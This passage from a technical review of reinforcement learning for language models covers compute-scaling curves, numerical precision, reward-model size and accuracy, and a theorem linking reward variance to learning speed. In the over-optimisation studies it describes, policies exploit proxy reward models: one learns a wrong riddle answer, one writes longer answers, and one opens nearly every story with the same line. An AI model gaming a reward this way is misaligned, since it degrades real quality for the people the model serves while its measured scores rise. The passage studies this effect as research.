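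| 16,000 | 50% | 67% |
| No limit | 50% | 70% |

The curves cross at about 4,600 GPU-hours. A team that compared the recipes at 2,000 GPU-hours would choose the fast one because it leads by 14 points there, but with unlimited compute that recipe would end up 20 points lower.

### The 400,000 GPU-hour study

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on comparisons of this kind. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They held out 1,000 of about 53,000 problems, and the policy answered each held-out problem 16 times every 100 training steps. For most fits, they excluded the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when scores rise quickly and less regularly. Three repeats of one recipe gave asymptotes within 0.015 of each other, so they treated 0.02 as the margin of error.

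The researchers began with a baseline recipe and changed one part at a time, in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and removed its parts one at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run. To test whether the curve could predict later results, they also trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours had an asymptote of 0.645, and the rest of the run followed it closely.

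This forecast was easier than the doubling of compute suggests. According to the fitted values, the policy had made 93% of its eventual gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% after 100,000, so the predicted rise over the second half of the run was about three points at most.

### What moved the asymptote

Computing the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised A from 0.52 to 0.61 in the baseline recipe. Changing the loss, the formula that turns scored answers into parameter updates, also raised A by a large margin.

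The loss matters because the policy keeps changing while other machines are still generating answers with slightly older parameters. To correct for this, the algorithm weights each token by the ratio of its probability under the current parameters to its probability when it was generated. With the baseline's loss, taken from a method called DAPO, the policy stops learning from a token once its ratio has moved too far in the direction of the update. An alternative called CISPO caps the ratio but lets the policy keep learning from every token. Changing the cut-off threshold in the DAPO loss was enough to change the asymptote.

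The larger runs with ScaleRL gave these fitted values:

| Run | A | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: 768 answers per update, about 14,000 tokens each | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| 512 answers per update | 0.605 | 2,818 | 1.77 |
| 2,048 answers per update | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Answers of up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

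Larger batches and longer answers both raised the limit by more than the margin of error, but they more than quadrupled the compute needed to reach the midpoint, so a short comparison would have made the standard settings look better. Switching to Scout, a larger model, raised the limit most, and Scout exceeded the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. The two models also differ in architecture and pretraining, so size may not explain the whole gain.

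### What mainly moved the speed

Khatri and colleagues conclude that several other choices mainly affect speed:

- **Loss averaging:** whether each answer, each prompt or each token counts equally in an update.
- **Normalisation:** whether to divide the advantages by their spread, and over which group of answers to measure it.
- **Curriculum:** whether to drop prompts that the policy already solves at least 90% of the time.
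- **Asynchronous generation:** how the machines that write answers and those that train share their work. In the faster arrangement, the writing machines receive new parameters after every update, even halfway through an answer, so less time goes to waste.

The list makes the division look cleaner than it is. The asymptote rose when the team added the curriculum to the baseline, and also when they left prompts out of the loss calculation if their answers were all right or all wrong. In one place they say the two asynchronous methods have similar asymptotes, but in an appendix they name the choice between them as one of the few that shift the asymptote.

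The leave-one-out runs make the division even less clear. Starting from ScaleRL, the team returned one component at a time to its baseline setting. Every asymptote stayed within the 0.02 margin of error, including those for the old loss and the old numerical precision, but the runs differed in speed. When all the runs were fitted with the same asymptote, B was 2.01 for ScaleRL and 1.77 with the DAPO loss. If the midpoints were equal, the run with the DAPO loss would need about 16% more compute to reach 90% of the gain.

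Adding the precision fix to the baseline thus raised the limit by nine points, while removing it from ScaleRL made almost no difference. If each component had been a separate bottleneck, removing any one of them should have lowered the limit again. Instead, the components' effects seem to overlap. A loss that tolerates errors in the probability ratios may give much of the same benefit as a number format that prevents them. The overlap was only partial, because removing the fix from ScaleRL did hurt the larger Scout model.

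### Rounding errors as a bottleneck

Reinforcement learning systems usually run the policy in two programs, one built to generate answers quickly and one built to update the parameters. With the same parameters, both should give a token the same probability, but they round intermediate results differently. The probability ratio in the loss then differs from 1 even when the policy has not changed, which biases the updates.

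BF16, the usual 16-bit format, can represent very large and very small numbers but is coarse. The next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.008, compared with about 1.001 in FP16, an older 16-bit format. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, found that switching to FP16 made the disagreement between the two programs about 24 times smaller over whole answers.

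They also built a test that separates the limits of the training recipe from those of the model. They sampled 40 answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model for each problem in a mathematics collection and kept the 1,460 problems it solved between 20% and 80% of the time. Since the model could already solve each of these problems some of the time, a sound training method should bring its accuracy on them close to 100%.

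With BF16, standard GRPO peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another before collapsing. It reached 95% with the one correction that kept it stable. With FP16, a much simpler algorithm reached 99%, and its score on the AIME 2024 competition was 39% instead of 34%. The differences between algorithms also almost disappeared with FP16.

The model, problems and verifier were the same throughout, so the recipe caused the lower plateaus. Testing the starting model would not have revealed this, because it scored about 30% on AIME in either format. Someone who saw only the BF16 runs could easily have blamed the base model or looked for a better algorithm.

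Better precision does not always raise the limit. *Relax* (2026) describes a similar comparison on a model with 4 billion parameters, in which FP16 reduced the average disagreement per token from 0.0122 to 0.0016 on a logarithmic scale. The average reward turned positive after about 15 steps instead of 30, but the final rewards differed by less than 0.03. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, likewise list precision among the changes that mostly affect speed. Both outcomes are plausible, because rounding errors may only slow a stable run, but they lower the best score of a run they derail.

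### Plateaus that another recipe raised

Other recipes have moved policies off a plateau, although sometimes only slightly. *BroRL* (2025) started from a model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning with 16 answers per prompt. Another 535 steps with the same settings raised its maths score from 61.69 to 62.02. Using 512 answers per prompt instead raised it to 62.62 in 107 steps, with a similar total number of answers and in less time. Sampling more answers per prompt also helped on code and logic puzzles, but the extra gain on each was at most about 1.3 points.

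*IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied the same setting with about 120,000 GPU-hours and three base models. Runs with few answers per problem were ahead early but levelled off lower, while runs with more answers kept improving for longer. On fairly easy problems, sampling more answers helped up to 512 per problem, and going to 2,048 brought no further gain. On hard problems the benefit stopped earlier, because much of the extra sampling went to problems the policy could not solve at all.

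This qualifies a result from the ScaleRL study, in which Khatri and colleagues varied the number of answers per prompt from 8 to 32, kept the total per update fixed, and saw little change in the fitted curve. They suggested that differences might appear with much larger batches, and Cheng, Xie and colleagues did find them there. The training data can also set the limit. When Cheng, Xie and colleagues reduced the problem set from 6,000 to 500, the policy overfitted, and 512 answers per problem did worse than 256.

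A larger change to the training recipe can exceed a fitted asymptote. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to prove 3,323 mathematical statements in Lean, a language in which a program can check every proof. They fitted the same curve to the share of statements proved at least once. They then added a second copy of the model to generate easier problems related to the unproved statements, and a third to judge whether those problems were relevant and clearly stated. This recipe passed the fitted asymptote of their best ordinary reinforcement learning run, and its asymptote was 7% higher. It proved almost 10% of the 1,346 statements that the ordinary run had never proved, although it had about twice as many attempts.

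### How far to trust a fitted asymptote

An asymptote is hard to estimate before the curve bends. Far below the midpoint, the formula is approximately

$$R(C) \approx R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{C_{\text{mid}}^{\,B}}\; C^{B}$$

Early scores can therefore determine the fraction in front of C^B, but not A and C_mid separately. Suppose two policies both have a B of 2. One will eventually gain 30 points, with its midpoint at 10,000 GPU-hours, and the other will gain 60, with its midpoint at about 14,100. After 3,000 GPU-hours they have gained 2.5 and 2.6 points, a difference that evaluation noise would hide.

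*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which relates pretraining loss to results after reinforcement learning, had this problem. Most of its runs covered only the early part of the curve, and only the runs of models with 20 million parameters gave enough information to fit an asymptote. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) fitted a different saturating curve to how far ahead small models learned to look. The data gave a clear lower bound on each model's limit, but the upper bound was very uncertain for the two models furthest from saturation.

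The predicted limit also depends on the formula used. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the first half of their longest run, leaving out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, and it predicted an asymptote of 1.0, meaning that the policy would eventually solve every problem. When they left out the first 5,000 GPU-hours instead, the prediction fell to 0.74. Their own formula gave 0.645 with either cutoff, and the run did flatten near 0.65. This result supports their formula for this recipe, but a team with only the early data would have had to assume which formula was right.

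Bailey and colleagues' fits were also fairly stable, since removing the last 30% of the data lowered the fitted asymptote by only 1.6%. They still use fitted asymptotes only to supplement long runs, because nobody can observe the true asymptote.

Unstable runs also make the ceiling harder to estimate. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) used the best observed score as the ceiling for runs that did not follow the curve at all. The early ScaleRL comparisons have a similar weakness. The baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, while the version with the precision fix stayed stable until about 6,000. The rise from 0.52 to 0.61 is therefore based on much shorter runs than the 100,000 GPU-hour forecast is.

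### Beyond the training problems

Khatri and colleagues tested their forecasts on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, ran a broader test with a 14-billion-parameter model. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of two runs and continued both runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. They fitted both the S-shaped curve and a rule with no limit, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points.

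The two formulas were often nearly indistinguishable over the first 200 steps, and both explained more than 99% of the variance on average. They diverged only after that, when the run trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the formula without a limit and the run trained on mathematics and code flattened in line with the S-shaped curve. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics benchmarks but much less reliable for coding and planning.

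A rising score on held-out problems does not rule out a plateau on other benchmarks. In the ScaleRL study, runs with small batches kept improving on the held-out problems after they had stopped improving elsewhere.

The ranking of recipes may not carry over to other tasks either. Bailey and colleagues chose CISPO as a baseline because it had done so well in the ScaleRL study, but on Lean proofs it came last of the three methods they compared. The policy's answers soon became too similar for it to learn much from them. Adding the invented problems had raised the limit with a different loss, but it left the limit essentially unchanged with CISPO. The policy trained with CISPO solved most of the invented problems either every time or never. The copy that wrote them received no reward in either case, so it could not learn to write more useful ones.

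## What happens when only the reward model is improved

Khatri and colleagues changed the training recipe but kept the same way of scoring answers. For tasks where nothing can check an answer, the reward model is an obvious stage to upgrade, and developers want to know how much upgrading it will improve the policy. The published results conflict. Three studies from 2024 found gains that soon levelled off or reversed, while most later studies found that better reward models kept producing better policies. The experiments from before 2025 used models far weaker than today's, and their results are now mainly of historical interest, although researchers still use their methods.

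### A reward model that stands in for people

Measuring over-optimisation requires knowing the true quality of many answers, and collecting that many human judgements is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used 90,000 of its choices between pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each smaller model and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's answers.

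The gold score typically rose, peaked and then fell while the small model's score kept rising. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. When a small reward model picked the best of 10 answers, it chose "A sponge", but when it picked from 100, it chose an answer about a tornado. Its score for the chosen answer rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

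Averaged over many prompts, the gold score R followed a simple formula for best-of-N selection and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The coefficient α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it later. Both coefficients have different values for the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

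In the formula for reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at a distance of e^(α/β − 1), where it equals β times that distance. Gao and colleagues found that α was nearly the same for reward models of every size, while β fell smoothly as they grew. If α is 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak from 1.36 to 1.79 and moves it from a distance of 2.7 to 4.5. A larger reward model therefore raises the peak gold score and lets the policy train for longer before quality falls. Gao and colleagues saw no plateau up to 3 billion parameters, but the coefficients changed roughly with the logarithm of size, so each further equal drop in β required another doubling of the reward model's size.

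More training data for the reward model also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons changed nothing, whereas training on 8,000 different ones gave substantially better results.

The team also upgraded the policy while keeping the reward model fixed. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than the smaller one and gained less from optimisation. Both peaked at almost the same distance, and the reward model overrated both by about the same amount. The team tested only two policy sizes, so this is weak evidence for a general rule.

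The main weakness of the design is that the gold model has the same architecture as the reward models it trains, so they may share errors that the experiment cannot detect. For the prompt about holes and water, the best of 30,000 answers was about potholes, and the gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the answer about a sponge.

### The plateaus reported in 2024

In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) paired each of ten reward models with each of ten policies, a design that can reveal a bottleneck at higher levels of quality. All of them started from LLaMa2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, with different amounts of training data. The policies were trained to imitate up to 10,000 answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and the reward models were trained on up to 100,000 comparisons. Each pair then went through 200 steps of proximal policy optimisation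 (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm at the time, and GPT-4 scored the resulting answers out of ten.

Upgrading the policy or the reward model generally helped at first, but beyond a certain quality it brought no further gain. Lu and colleagues report that the score levelled off even when both were improved together, so something other than the weaker of the two must have limited these runs.

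They suspected that the reward model could not judge the policy's own answers. To test this, they had two of the policies answer the same 1,000 prompts and asked people which answer to each was better. The best reward model disagreed with people 35% of the time according to the paper's abstract, but about 40% according to the main text. An appendix supports the higher figure, reporting 60.5% agreement, where guessing would give 50%. People also disagree with each other about close answers, so part of the mismatch may not be the reward model's error.

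Agreement stayed near 60% when the team used base models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, and they concluded that scale does not remove the mismatch. However, the larger reward models were also hardly better on the ordinary benchmark, where accuracy rose only from 66.1% to 67.6%. These figures assume that two column headings in the appendix are swapped, as the size of the numbers suggests. The test therefore provides little evidence about what a clearly better reward model would do.

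Removing the prompts on which the reward model and people disagreed did improve the policy (p < 0.05). Because human checks are too slow for routine use, Lu and colleagues also proposed an automatic measure called SEAM. For each prompt x, it takes a set of misleading answers rᵢ, such as flawed ones that GPT-4 wrote on request, and adds up

$$\text{SEAM}(x) = \sum_i P(r_i \mid x)\;\epsilon(r_i)$$

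P is the probability that the policy would write a given answer. The error ε is how far the reward model scores that answer above a known good one, or zero if the answer scores lower. A prompt is harmful when the policy is likely to write answers that the reward model overrates.

In practice the team replaced P with its per-token logarithm, which is negative, so the lowest values mark the worst prompts. Taken literally, this also gives more weight to answers the policy is unlikely to write, which is the opposite of the definition's purpose. Still, using SEAM to drop the worst fifth of the prompts improved the results by 4.5%, while dropping a random fifth made no significant difference. With the GPT-4 version of the measure, the final score also kept rising somewhat beyond the old plateau.

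The reward model's errors on certain prompts therefore probably caused part of the plateau. The training runs may also have contributed, because they were short and used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than highly accurate ones. They trained three sizes of T5, an early family of language models from Google, to answer factual questions. They used separate reward models to score relevance, factuality and completeness, and varied these reward models' accuracy by training them for 2 to 5,730 steps.

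The "highly accurate" reward models had accuracies of only 69% to 77%, depending on the task. Three other reward models judged the final policies, and their accuracies of 70%, 78% and 71% were hardly better than those of the best models under test. Two raters who are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors agree on only 58% of comparisons. Averaging over many answers reduces random error, but it doesn't remove any biases that a judge shares with some of the reward models under test.

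The most accurate reward models were also among those trained for longest, so the result could be due to overfitting rather than accuracy. Chen and colleagues suggest this themselves and note that they used only one dataset and one reward model architecture. Their results show that a small gain in accuracy can fail to help, but they are weak evidence that accuracy does harm.

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, used stronger models and varied the size of the reward model. The policy was a version of GLM4, a Chinese open model, with 9 billion parameters, and it averaged 50.7 on five benchmarks before reinforcement learning. After PPO, the averages were:

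| Reward model | 4 answers per prompt | 16 answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| 32 billion parameters | 53.5 | 53.6 |

With four answers per prompt, the larger reward model added 1.2 points to the 1.6 gained by training with the smaller one, a 75% increase in the gain. With 16 answers per prompt, it added 0.6 points, so the interaction is −0.6. The same comparison with GRPO gives −0.8. The benefits of sampling more answers and using a better reward model seem to overlap, perhaps because both reduce noise in the updates, although differences this small could be chance.

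The benefit of a larger reward model was clearest on reasoning tasks. On AlignBench, a test of open-ended conversation in Chinese, the smaller reward model produced better policies. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one had overfitted to noise in the human preferences.

Using the same reward models for best-of-N selection improved results considerably more than using them for training. The reward models could select better answers than the trained policy could write in one attempt, so the reinforcement learning method was part of the bottleneck. A developer who judged the reward models only by the trained policy would have underestimated them.

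Hou and colleagues kept a 32-billion-parameter reward model fixed and enlarged the policy. Reinforcement learning added an average of 4.4 points to the score of the 9-billion-parameter policy, but only 1.9 to that of the policy with about 200 billion parameters. These averages cover three difficult reasoning benchmarks, so they are not comparable with those in the table.

This could mean that the reward model was a bottleneck for the larger policy. But the gain also shrank when the reward model had 200 billion parameters, so the difference in size between the reward model and the policy cannot be the whole explanation. A stronger policy also has fewer mistakes left to correct.

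### Larger differences since 2025

In June 2025, Malik and colleagues still found that reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on their benchmark produced similarly good policies through PPO. The scores were useful only as a rough way to identify the weakest reward models. Policies performed significantly worse when their reward model had been trained on different kinds of prompts than they were.

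In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of sizes, using reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. The reward models scored 92.0, 93.2, 93.6 and 95.2 on the original RewardBench, the easier predecessor of the benchmark by Malik and colleagues.

The differences on that benchmark were small, but the policies differed noticeably. The policy trained with the largest reward model did best on ArenaHard, a helpfulness test, when the evaluation corrected for style. Its accuracy on AIME 2025 was about 3% higher than that of the policy trained with the smallest reward model, while code results differed by less than 1%. The policy trained with the smallest reward model raised its reward by writing longer answers, and its ArenaHard score dropped sharply once the evaluation corrected for style.

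The reward models' improvement from 92.0 to 95.2 is larger than it looks, because it removes about 40% of the remaining errors. However, Wang, Lee and colleagues warn that the reward model with the highest score does not always produce the best policy.

The comparison may also overstate the benefit of a larger reward model. All the runs used the recipe for the main models, which were trained with the 72-billion-parameter reward model and without a Kullback–Leibler penalty or any rescaling of extreme rewards. The team found that smaller reward models needed such measures to keep training stable, so those models might have done better with settings chosen for them.

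The closest relation between a rater's benchmark score and the resulting policy comes from *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of verifiers. Eighteen experts labeled 2,530 worked solutions to university-level science and engineering problems. A solution counted as valid only if the final answer was correct and the derivation was sound. The second condition matters because, in an earlier sample of answers from various models, 17% had reached the correct result through flawed reasoning.

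The team then trained two base models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, for 300 steps with each of several verifiers. Before training, the smaller model averaged 17.1 over seven benchmarks and the larger one averaged 24.8. In the table, the first two numeric columns show how often each verifier was right, and the last two show the trained models' average scores.

| Verifier | Judging answers only | Judging answers and derivations | Smaller policy | Larger policy |
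|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify (fixed rules) | 67.7 | 65.9 | 35.0 | 39.1 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 88.7 | 73.3 | 34.2 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.4 | 75.2 | 34.4 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.8 | 77.3 | 37.2 | 42.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 89.0 | 79.7 | 41.3 | 44.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.0 | 81.6 | 41.7 | 47.1 |

Across the five language-model verifiers, the policies' results rose almost linearly with combined accuracy on answers and derivations. A straight line explained 93.7% of the variation in results (R-squared) for the smaller policy and 92.0% for the larger one. Each extra point of verifier accuracy went with about 1.0 extra points for the smaller policy and 0.7 for the larger.

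Five verifiers are a small sample for such a claim. By the usual approximation, a 95% confidence interval for the first R-squared runs from about 0.35 to nearly 1. The fit also leaves out Math-Verify, a rule-based program that compares answers. It had the lowest accuracy of the six, but the smaller policy did better with it than with two of the language-model verifiers. Including it lowers R-squared to about 0.59 for the smaller policy and 0.85 for the larger one.

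The newest comparison is in creative writing, where no verifier can help. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy using judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The judges were language models that compared two stories and picked the better one. As in the 2022 experiment, a larger model served as the gold standard. This one had 32 billion parameters and had learned from Reddit votes.

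Raychev and colleagues ranked the policies by Elo, a chess rating system in which a lead of 100 points usually means winning 64% of comparisons. When the judge gave only a verdict, the policy reached 1467 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1513 with an 8-billion one and 1630 with a 14-billion one, so a judge more than three times the policy's size was still useful. Doubling the policy's size and keeping the 4-billion judge gave 1645, about the same benefit as using the 14-billion judge. When the judge reasoned before giving a verdict, results improved less regularly with its size, and the 8-billion judge did slightly better than the 14-billion one.

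These ratings depend on a gold model that supplied the judges' training labels and belongs to the same family as the judges. When the policy and the judge both had 4 billion parameters and the judge gave only verdicts, 94% of the stories the policy wrote at its peak began with the same line. Human readers might have penalized that repetition heavily.

### The range tested

The conflict is partly a matter of wording. Hou and colleagues called the gain from their larger reward model modest, yet it added 2.1 points on one mathematics benchmark and 2.5 on a science benchmark when training used four answers per prompt. Wang, Lee and colleagues stressed the value of size because a reward model ten times as large produced a gain of about 3% on a different mathematics test. The effects on reasoning may well be similar.

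The size of the range also matters if quality rises by a fixed amount with each doubling, roughly as the fits by Gao and colleagues and by Raychev and colleagues suggest. Going from 9 to 32 billion parameters is less than two doublings, while going from 7 to 72 billion is more than three. Lu and colleagues varied the amount of data instead, and their last step, from 50,000 to 100,000 comparisons, was a single doubling. Noise can easily hide the gain from one doubling and make it look like a plateau.

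A real plateau is also possible if the policy limits the gain. In *PRIME*, replacing GPT-OSS-20B with GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier added 0.4 points to the smaller policy and 2.3 to the larger one, which is consistent with the smaller policy being the bottleneck. But between the worst and best of the five language-model verifiers, the smaller policy gained more (7.5 points against 6.4). The evidence for a policy bottleneck therefore comes from one verifier upgrade and a handful of runs.

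### Checkable answers and preferences

A verifier with a reference answer has an easier task than a reward model, because the correct answer stays the same as the policy changes, while a reward model's scores become less reliable. This could explain why the relation was so regular in *PRIME* and why Hou and colleagues' larger reward model helped with reasoning but not with conversation.

This cannot explain every result, because Wang, Lee and colleagues and Raychev and colleagues found steady or large gains on preference tasks. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, mathematics scores improved even though the training included no mathematics prompts. The team had removed them because the reward model scored mathematics answers less reliably than a program would, and leaving them in had lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2%. The team attributes the improvement in reasoning to shorter and less repetitive answers,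 which left the policy more room to finish its reasoning within the length limit.

### Whether the benchmark measures what training uses

In *PRIME*, a verifier's accuracy on final answers alone predicts the trained policy's score with an R-squared of about 0.55 for the smaller policy and 0.44 for the larger, far below the figures for accuracy on answers and derivations together. CompassVerifier-32B and GPT-OSS-20B judged final answers almost equally well, but the smaller policy scored seven points lower when trained with CompassVerifier-32B, which caught 5% of the solutions that reached a correct answer through flawed reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B caught 37%.

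Wang, Guo and colleagues also tested the effect directly by using GPT-OSS-120B to check either the final answer alone or the derivation as well. Adding the derivation check raised the smaller policy's average score from 37.1 to 41.7 and the larger policy's from 43.2 to 47.1. Both cases used the same network, so its size and general ability cannot explain the difference. However, the larger policy's score on SuperGPQA, a broad test of graduate-level knowledge, fell from 41.3 to 31.6.

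A similar pattern appears with preferences. *R-Align* (2026) compares two benchmark scores for reward models that explain their verdicts and reports that the share of correct verdicts only weakly predicted the quality of the trained policies. A score that also required sound reasons had a correlation of 0.947 with policy quality on one benchmark and above 0.92 on the others.

Standard benchmarks also test reward models on stored answers, whereas training uses the policy's own. The 40% mismatch that Lu and colleagues measured is one sign of this difference. *Rufus-Air* (2026), which documents an open training recipe, describes another. Of the prompt collections considered, HelpSteer3 had the widest average gap between the reward model's scores for good and bad stored answers, which suggested that answers to its prompts would be easy to judge. During training, however, the reward model scored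 the policy's answers to these prompts unreliably. The reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse, so the developers switched to another collection. One partial remedy is to measure the reward model's accuracy on examples from the policy's own training set, as *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) does.

Raychev and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy and the quality of the policy it trains can diverge even within a single training run. They saved versions of one judge as it learned to reason about stories, during which its accuracy on stored stories rose from 59.7% to 82.3%. The version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than the final one. Judges that reasoned first were more accurate on stored stories in every matched comparison, but judges that gave only a verdict produced the higher-rated policy in seven out of eight. The gold model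 also gave only verdicts, which may have favoured judges of the same kind. When a different model compared the two sets of stories, it chose those from verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, close to chance.

Accuracy also does not measure the gaps between a reward model's scores, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a policy can learn very slowly if those scores are too close together.

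## Why an accurate reward model can teach badly

The size of a policy-gradient update depends on the gaps between the reward model's scores, especially those between answers the policy is likely to write. A reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly can therefore train a policy more slowly than one that ranks most pairs incorrectly, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves.

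### Accuracy and reward variance

The reward variance for a prompt x measures how much the scores differ among the policy's own answers:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r)^2\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Here r̄ is the average score of the policy's answers. In the second form, the variance is half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers from the policy. The same reward model can therefore produce a high variance with one policy and a low variance with another.

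The simplest kind of policy has one adjustable number, called a logit, for each possible answer, and a higher logit makes that answer more probable. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to the logit of answer i is

$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial \theta_i} = \pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

If the likely answers all have nearly the same score, the bracket is close to zero for each of them. An unlikely answer may have a very different score, but its π_i is tiny. The objective is therefore flat, meaning that small changes to the parameters barely alter the expected reward, so training has almost no gradient to follow.

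### Three answers and two reward models

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with true qualities of 1, 0.5 and 0. The policy produces them 20%, 40% and 40% of the time, so its average true quality is 0.4. One reward model ranks the answers correctly but gives them nearly equal scores. Another gives them widely spaced scores but ranks C above B. The table shows the effect of one training step, which adds the gradient to the logits.

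| | Perfect order, narrow gaps | One pair wrong, wide gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of A, B, C | 0.52, 0.51, 0.50 | 1.0, 0.0, 0.2 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Average score | 0.508 | 0.280 |
| Reward variance | 0.000056 | 0.1376 |
| Gradient for A, B, C | +0.0024, +0.0008, −0.0032 | +0.144, −0.112, −0.032 |
| New probabilities (%) | 20.06, 40.05, 39.89 | 23.67, 36.64, 39.69 |
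| New true quality | 0.4008 | 0.4199 |

For example, the second model scores A 0.72 above the average, and the policy writes A 20% of the time, so A's gradient is 0.2 × 0.72 = 0.144. The less accurate model improved true quality about 24 times as much as the more accurate one, even though it wrongly made B less likely.

With enough training, both policies would always write A, because both reward models score it highest. Narrow gaps would then affect only the speed of learning. If the objective includes a Kullback–Leibler penalty, however, they also lower the limit. The best policy under that objective has probabilities proportional to

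$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With β at 0.05, training on the first reward model cannot raise the share of A above 25%, which leaves true quality at 0.46. Training on the second raises true quality to almost 1.

### What the theorem says

The main theorem assumes that training follows the exact gradient in very small steps. Let V be the reward variance of the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts, and let t_γ be the time needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by γ. Then

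$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{c}{V^{1/3}}$$

The constant c depends on γ, the strength of the penalty, the maximum answer length, and how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. The bound applies to true quality as well as to the reward model's own score. If V is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer.

The proof first shows that the gradient is small. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that an answer's score is more than a distance d from the average is at most V/d², where V is the variance of the scores. These outliers can add an amount proportional to V/d² to the gradient, and the remaining answers an amount proportional to d. Setting d to the cube root of V makes both amounts proportional to V^{1/3}. The proof then shows that a low variance can grow only slowly, so training cannot quickly leave the flat region.

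This is a lower bound, so low variance guarantees slow learning, but high variance does not guarantee fast learning. A second theorem applies to policies with one logit per answer. For any such starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes learning arbitrarily slow, while another that gets almost every pair wrong makes it fast. The inaccurate model gives a high score to a single good answer and ranks all the others backwards, like the second model in the table. With 1,000 possible answers, it would be right about only 0.2% of pairs. The guarantee of fast learning still depends on the policy writing the good answer fairly often, because the upper bound on learning time grows as that answer becomes rarer.

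At almost any level of accuracy, training is fast with some reward models and slow with others, but none of this makes accuracy harmful. For best-of-N selection, which uses only the order of the scores, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

Multiplying all the scores by a constant may not solve the problem in real training. The researchers tried this in preliminary experiments and saw the same trends as before. It works in the example, where multiplying the first model's scores by 50 would raise true quality to 0.441 in one step, more than the second model achieves. But the example uses exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from a few sampled answers. When the true gradient is tiny, the estimate may be mostly noise, and multiplying the scores amplifies the noise too.

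### One reward model, two policies

A third theorem shows that the best reward model can depend on the policy. Suppose A and B are both excellent answers. One reward model gives A a score of 1 and everything else −1, and another does the same for B. A policy that produces A 30% of the time and B 0.01% of the time has a reward variance of 0.84 with the first model and 0.0004 with the second, so it learns quickly from the first and hardly at all from the second. A policy with those two probabilities swapped gets the opposite results, even if both policies start with the same average quality.

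A reward model might clearly separate bad answers from mediocre ones but give all good answers about the same score. It would then be useful for training a weak policy but do little for a strong one. A benchmark that gives each reward model one score for all policies cannot show this difference.

### Experiments with reward models of up to 8 billion parameters

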